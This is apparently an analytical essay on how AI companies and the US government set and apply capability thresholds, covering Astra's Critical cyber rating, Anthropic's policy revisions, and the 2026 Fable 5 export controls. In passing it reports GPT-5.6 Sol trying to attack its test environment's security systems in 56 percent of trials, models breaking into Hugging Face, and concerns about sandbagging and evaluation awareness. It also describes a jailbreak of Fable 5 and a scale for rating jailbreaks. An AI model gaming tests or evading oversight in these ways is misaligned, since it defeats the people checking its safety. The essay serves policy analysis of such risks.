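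Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. The update added a second kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

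The wording of some capability thresholds makes judgement hard to avoid. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for how much help is meaningful. The 2021 baseline is also hard to measure when the volunteers in a trial have been using chatbots for years.

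A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Testers can see whether a model completes an attack without help, but they may disagree about whether the target was reasonably hardened, because a network built for a test may lack the alarms and staff of a real one. NIST can compare face recognition algorithms by fixing the false match rate and counting the matches each one misses, but OpenAI's wording doesn't specify anything to count.

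### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training to make weapons. It said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

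In one test, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a model, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The model helped people score about two and a half times as high, but the scores don't measure how many of them could have carried out their plans.

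OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and runs software on a user's behalf. The company treated it as High in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, as well as a system's ability to use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

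Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first such rating in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

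In all three cases, uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards, much as the EU's compute presumption holds until a provider rebuts it. This is a sensible rule for a company that cannot measure capabilities precisely, but it makes a High rating less informative than it seems. The public learns only that the company was unsure whether the model can do what the threshold describes.

### Mythos Preview, restricted without a threshold

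On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it gave access to large technology and security companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became common. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

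Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company could not declare that the model had crossed one or that it was unable to rule this out. It chose to restrict the model anyway, before the US government acted over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A list of thresholds can leave things out, as France found with its list of permitted video functions. Anthropic could fill the gap because it was free to do more than its policy required. A regulator applying a statute would usually need a legal basis to do the same. A less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model to everyone.

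### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that level.

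The evidence came from three kinds of test. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

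These attacks are stronger evidence than an exam score because they worked on real software. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI still had to infer that a model able to break into those could break into many others, which is plausible but was not tested.

The rating led OpenAI to halt some work and spend more computing power on monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. After August 7, it stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It estimated that this monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing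 power as the activity being monitored. The largest training run stayed on hold until August 28.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on September 3. Most users got a restricted version, and the most advanced cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tests in which users tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, but OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

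OpenAI classified Astra by its latent capability but released it because of its safeguards, and the EU treats general-purpose models the same way. A bank's security team and an anonymous user can do different things with the same model.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical models. On August 18, 2026 OpenAI promised a revision. Two weeks later it rated Astra under the 2025 wording and described the necessary safeguards in the same post that declared them sufficient. Although this can be read as OpenAI specifying the standard as it had undertaken to do, it did so for a model it had already built and was about to release, which thresholds written in advance should prevent.

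### What a test can establish

Test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI aims to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses, the highest settings and the best available scaffolding, and they may train the model further if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The company still treats any single result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

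Allowing a model repeated attempts can greatly change a test result. If a model completes an attack in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The same model would therefore look weak to a tester who allows one attempt and dangerous to one who allows 50. The 92 percent figure is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can often try again easily and see at once whether the attack has worked. In biology, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, the 5 percent figure may be closer to the truth.

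Tests also become less useful over time. Once a model gets everything right, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't show how much further its abilities go or distinguish it from a stronger successor. Old questions also end up on the internet and then in training data. OpenAI's remedy of writing a new test from recent flaws works only until that test becomes outdated too. A test that every new model passes can't show that any of them is below the threshold, so companies become more likely to say they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed it.

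A model that scores high on a test may still give an attacker little help. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies and supplements them with "deep dives", which can include expert attempts at misuse and studies in a real laboratory. The gap between test results and the actual threat is widest in biology. A model can answer questions about why an experiment failed, but a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Nobody can run the decisive test, which would be to see whether novices can make a weapon with the model's help. Researchers can come much closer to such a test in cybersecurity, because they can attack a copy of the real software and report the flaws afterwards.

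Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real conditions, as a risk the company is still researching. Anthropic's 2026 policy acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

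The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill. A model can't fake a working attack on a browser, but it could behave well because it suspects a trap. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Better training may well explain the difference, but Astra would have produced the same result if it had recognised the trap.

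### Thresholds rewritten as models approached them

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, attached fixed tests and protections to each level of capability. According to GovAI, the policy's central promise was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, often shortly before or after a threshold became relevant.

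In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the tests it had specified in advance with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also changed the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of stronger protections. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify those protections. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a general method of tricking the filters was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

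Anthropic had the most trouble with the AI research threshold. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations even if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

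OpenAI has a similar clause, which allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. At both companies, then, what happens after a model crosses a threshold depends partly on what competitors do. A law that applied the same duties to all AI companies would remove much of this reason for weakening safeguards.

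Companies have also changed which abilities they set thresholds for. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. It had previously rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI said the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with persuasion through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because OpenAI is still responsible for its own part even if some of the response must come from society. Five months later Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about much the same technology and added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

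Critics can reasonably see a pattern of companies loosening rules as the rules begin to constrain them. The companies say that the early thresholds were guesses and that they learned more from testing, which is also credible for several of the changes. If a threshold covers a form of self-copying that turns out to be harmless, it is worth correcting. But when the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed a threshold to fix a mistake or to suit itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight by a board committee. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed these risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin,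 2026).

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to set a number, even with good intentions. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If, in a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and get three times as much out of each operation, "effective" compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

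In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition again. Under the new version, steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI. The revision fits that purpose, but a company could now come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

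Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a securities filing of November 10, the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's direction.

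METR, an outside reviewer, had already questioned the timing in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it wrote with access to a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

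The announcement triggers only some of the threshold's duties. Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded has crossed the threshold, and expected future models don't count. The company's promise to delay development until it can show that the risk is contained also covers a model it will "imminently develop", but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one too.

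## The United States in 2026: a classified cyber threshold and export controls

In June 2026 the US government twice tried to restrict AI models because of what they could do, without waiting for Congress. President Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, to help set a classified threshold for hacking ability. Developers could choose whether to take part. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory licence requirement on two Anthropic models by name, without stating a threshold.

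### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), is about defending government computers, but Section 3 is about AI developers. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to produce a test and a procedure.

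The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and White House advisers, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, section 3 has no compute or revenue threshold, so in principle a small company's model could qualify as easily as one of OpenAI's. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

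Under the procedure, a developer may:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
3. choose those partners together with the government, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Trusted partners matter because a model that can break into a bank's network can also help the bank find its weak points before attackers do. In the order, Trump also told agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

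Section 3 also rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order alone. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part in the voluntary review, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers. A developer that declines to take part also never learns whether the NSA would have designated its model.

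### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House did not publish the resulting framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it. Later that month, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

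CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework by September 10. On October 13, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it by early December.

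It is therefore unclear whether the NSA has designated any model. OpenAI published its reasons for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so outsiders could judge whether attacks on one browser and one operating system justified the rating. The NSA has published no comparable explanation for them to assess.

### What secrecy protects

The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but several reasons are plausible. Published test questions end up in training data, which is why OpenAI wrote a new test for Astra. Publishing a test built on unrepaired flaws in real software would also help attackers. And the NSA's choice of targets might reveal which systems it finds hard to break into.

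These are stronger reasons to hide the test questions than to hide a general description of the threshold or the rules for the 30-day review. A school can publish its syllabus and pass mark while keeping the exam paper secret. Similarly, OpenAI's public definition of the Critical level contains nothing useful to a hacker.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and qualified staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' review would take time, but it would provide a check on the benchmark without making it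 public. However, the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body like NIST. The NSA presumably knows far more than NIST about breaking into networks, but it also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. A presidential memorandum of June 5, described by the Congressional Research Service, calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that the NSA kept using Mythos while the administration opposed giving more civilians access to it. The agency may still judge models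 accurately, but its interest in using them is a reason to want a second opinion.

Secrecy about the trusted partners is harder to defend. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner imagines the White House giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other. It could also hold back one company's model and let a rival release its own. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders could not easily tell. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does.

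According to the commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, most of the staff at AI developers lack security clearances, so the people building a model may not be allowed to know the rule it has to meet. A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake can do little except leave the scheme, because the executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can submit test results to contest the European Commission's compute presumption.

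### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests, added filters and monitored for patterns of misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme.

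Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) for Fable 5. They used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that the company apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

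Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access during an evaluation.

The requirement was a poor fit for the reported danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal could, but would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. Lutnick restricted foreigners' access because he was using export law, which governs what reaches foreigners.

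### Two accounts of the same weakness

In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Officials thought the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply. Several sources told the network that the government had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the public briefly had something close to an unguarded Mythos 5, which would explain why officials wanted it offline that day.

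A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic also gives a different technical account, in which the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Mythos. When Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks, many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the letter, Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release.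 It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of abilities.

Anthropic's evidence is specific, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. But the evidence comes from the company whose product was off the market, and it mainly covers what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. They may not have tried everything the jailbreak allowed. OpenAI treats its own test results as lower bounds for the same reason.

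If the officials' account of the disputed phone calls is right, they acted partly because of how the company behaved when they raised the alarm. Two companies with equally capable models and equally weak safeguards could then have received different treatment, depending on how quickly they cooperated.

### Eighteen days to restore access

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of a model ending up with the wrong users, and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He could change the list at any time. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the recipients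 as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, which remained under the same restrictions.

On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, twelve days later.

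The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. Sobhan lists the three things to which Anthropic had agreed:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. None of the three conditions is a measurable level of ability.

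Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own experts gave little support to the idea that the original safeguards were unusually weak.

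Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump had said that section 3 did not authorise approval before release. The Center for American Progress argues that the executive order is now voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The evidence for this is one legal order and one request that OpenAI granted. OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step, and it might have agreed even without Anthropic's example. Still, a company that depends on releasing models would be unwise to ignore such a request after June 12.

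Neither the Center for American Progress nor Anthropic denies that the government needs some power of this kind. The think tank accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to write the rules and courts to be able to review them. Anthropic favours letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

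### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter.

One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This was apparently the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, had covered only a model's weights. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not name the item.

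According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a way around this difficulty. A model's individual answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop an item already under export control. This theory would tie export control to what a model can tell people, which is close to a capability test. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

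The other ground was a regulation on military intelligence. It lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis. But the department used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not specify any military-intelligence use. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), which House members sent on June 18, also raised the worldwide requirement and called the action a significant new application of export powers.

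Both grounds also require an export. A user abroad types a question and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the model's weights or source code. The department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

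The government's best answer is probably distillation, which could let a foreign laboratory transfer some of a model's ability to its own model just by asking questions. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. When a company shows a program to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules control the source code that programmers write but not the object code that computers run, although a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. A court might not have found the comparison conclusive, since distillation could be much easier than reconstructing source code.

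Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic was not a party to the case. According to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, the company dropped the suit after the models became available again, so no court had to decide the case.

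The controls lasted 18 days, which left very little time to get a ruling. Lutnick could impose them again on the same two grounds, and the next customer to sue would have to start from the beginning.

### Two product names and no threshold

A developer can check from its own records whether a model is above 10^26 operations, but Lutnick's letter gave no way to work out whether a model other than Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would need a licence, or how much better Fable's safeguards had to be. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it did not rest on a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. It also observed that the government's existing bitter dispute with Anthropic made it hard to know whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company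 refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A published threshold would have made it easier to check whether the decision was motivated by safety or by this dispute.

In the government's defence, the executive order was ten days old and its benchmark was not due until August. An official who hears of a serious danger can't always wait for a definition. Safety regulators routinely recall products by name, and nobody expects them to define dangerous products in general first, but they normally say what is wrong with the product they recall.

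Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which officials could publish a control in a holding category of the export list once they know which technical features worry them. Every developer could then check its models against it. But if the control described a level of hacking ability, readers could infer roughly where the NSA had set its classified threshold.

### The bare model or the model as deployed

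Much of the argument about Fable 5 depends on whether one measures it with or without its safeguards. Without them, it is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company says that Fable 5 with its safeguards offers no unique offensive capability. The executive order refers to the cyber capabilities of "AI models" and does not mention safeguards. That wording suggests measuring the model without them, though the unpublished framework may be more specific.

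One advantage of rating the bare model is that the rating does not change when somebody posts a new jailbreak. It also reflects what a thief would get by stealing the weights, and testers can produce it before the developer has finished its filters. A safeguarded model is a little like the French police's copy of BriefCam, whose face recognition was supposed to stay off. But the police controlled whether it was on, whereas a model's users may be trying to defeat its safeguards, so the ability behind them deserves more attention.

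The disadvantage is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would always share a tier. If that tier limited public release, developers could not lift the limits by improving safeguards, and people who wanted help with an essay or a spreadsheet would lose access to the model, as hackers would. Developers would also have less reason to spend money on filters.

A rating of the model as deployed better reflects the actual danger, which is what users can get out of it. But somebody has to measure the safeguards, and Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If one successful jailbreak were enough for a model to be rated as though it had no safeguards, every public model would soon be rated that way. A workable rule has to account for how severe a jailbreak is.

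Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works for a few narrow tasks | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
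| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Is already widely known online |

The scale shows where the two sides in the June dispute differed, though it would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic would have given the Amazon jailbreak a low score for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things, and a low score for breadth. Officials who believed the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's full abilities would have scored it high on both. A tester could investigate that disagreement by trying harder tasks with the jailbreak, which is more productive than arguing over whether a jailbreak exists.

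Counting reported jailbreaks would be a poor way to rate a model. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some jailbreaks only unlock requests within this margin, and Anthropic classifies all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as this kind. A cautious developer could therefore accumulate more reported jailbreaks than a careless one because it blocks more requests.

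Block rates can also overstate protection, because an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 99 percent of independent attempts, somebody who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Account monitoring may catch the attacker before the hundredth attempt, and the answers that get through may be useless. Anthropic says the rare answers that escape its new filter aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But a regulator would have to test the filter, the monitoring and the answers together to measure the overall protection.

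A rating of a deployed system also goes out of date. Fable 5's weights may not have changed between June 9 and July 1, but its safeguards came under suspicion within three days and had improved by the time the model returned. Any tier based on safeguards would need frequent retesting and a rule for what happens to customers in the meantime.

The two ratings measure different dangers, so a law could use both. A developer's duty to protect a model from theft, or to let the government test it early, makes most sense if it depends on what the model can do without safeguards. Limits on who may use the model should also take its safeguards into account, including the choice of users. The EU's rules for general-purpose models roughly follow this division.

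Lutnick's letters do not consistently fit a rating of either the bare model or the model as deployed. If the concern was the bare model, it made sense to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, but a new filter should not have been enough to lift the restriction on Fable 5. If the concern was the model as deployed, the filter was a sensible remedy, but restricting Mythos 5 needed a separate reason, because the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards and Mythos 5 had gone only to organisations that Anthropic trusted.

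## Proposals for writing capability tiers into law

Developers could not tell from the NSA's classified test or Lutnick's letters which abilities would bring which duties. A statute could specify this in advance, and researchers, think tanks and one AI company have proposed five main ways of deciding what it should cover. Some would make capability the trigger from the start, while others would begin with something easier to measure.

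### Compute first, tests afterwards

The most cautious design keeps training compute as the trigger but gives it a smaller role. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues treat it as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to test it for dangerous abilities, and the law could reserve its heavier duties for models found to have them.

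As with the EU's presumption, a developer can tell in advance that it will cross the line, so it can tighten its security before training begins. Most small firms also avoid the cost of thorough testing.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view, with less enthusiasm, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047. They advise legislators who use compute at all to use it as an inexpensive first screen. They argue that a threshold should generally match the purpose of the law, so a law against misuse of dangerous abilities should ideally depend on test results. They compare this with the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure. AI testing has no such settled method. Pistillo and colleagues point out that competing benchmarks measure similar abilities,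 so two evaluators could choose different ones.

The two works differ on which kind of threshold outsiders can check more easily. Pistillo and colleagues think compute is easier, since cloud companies already record chip use for billing, while evaluators need a lot of access to a model to test it properly. Bommasani and colleagues in effect argue that capability is easier, since an outsider can repeat a test but may have to monitor a developer's computers to verify its compute. Which is easier depends on whether the regulator has access to the model or to the billing records.

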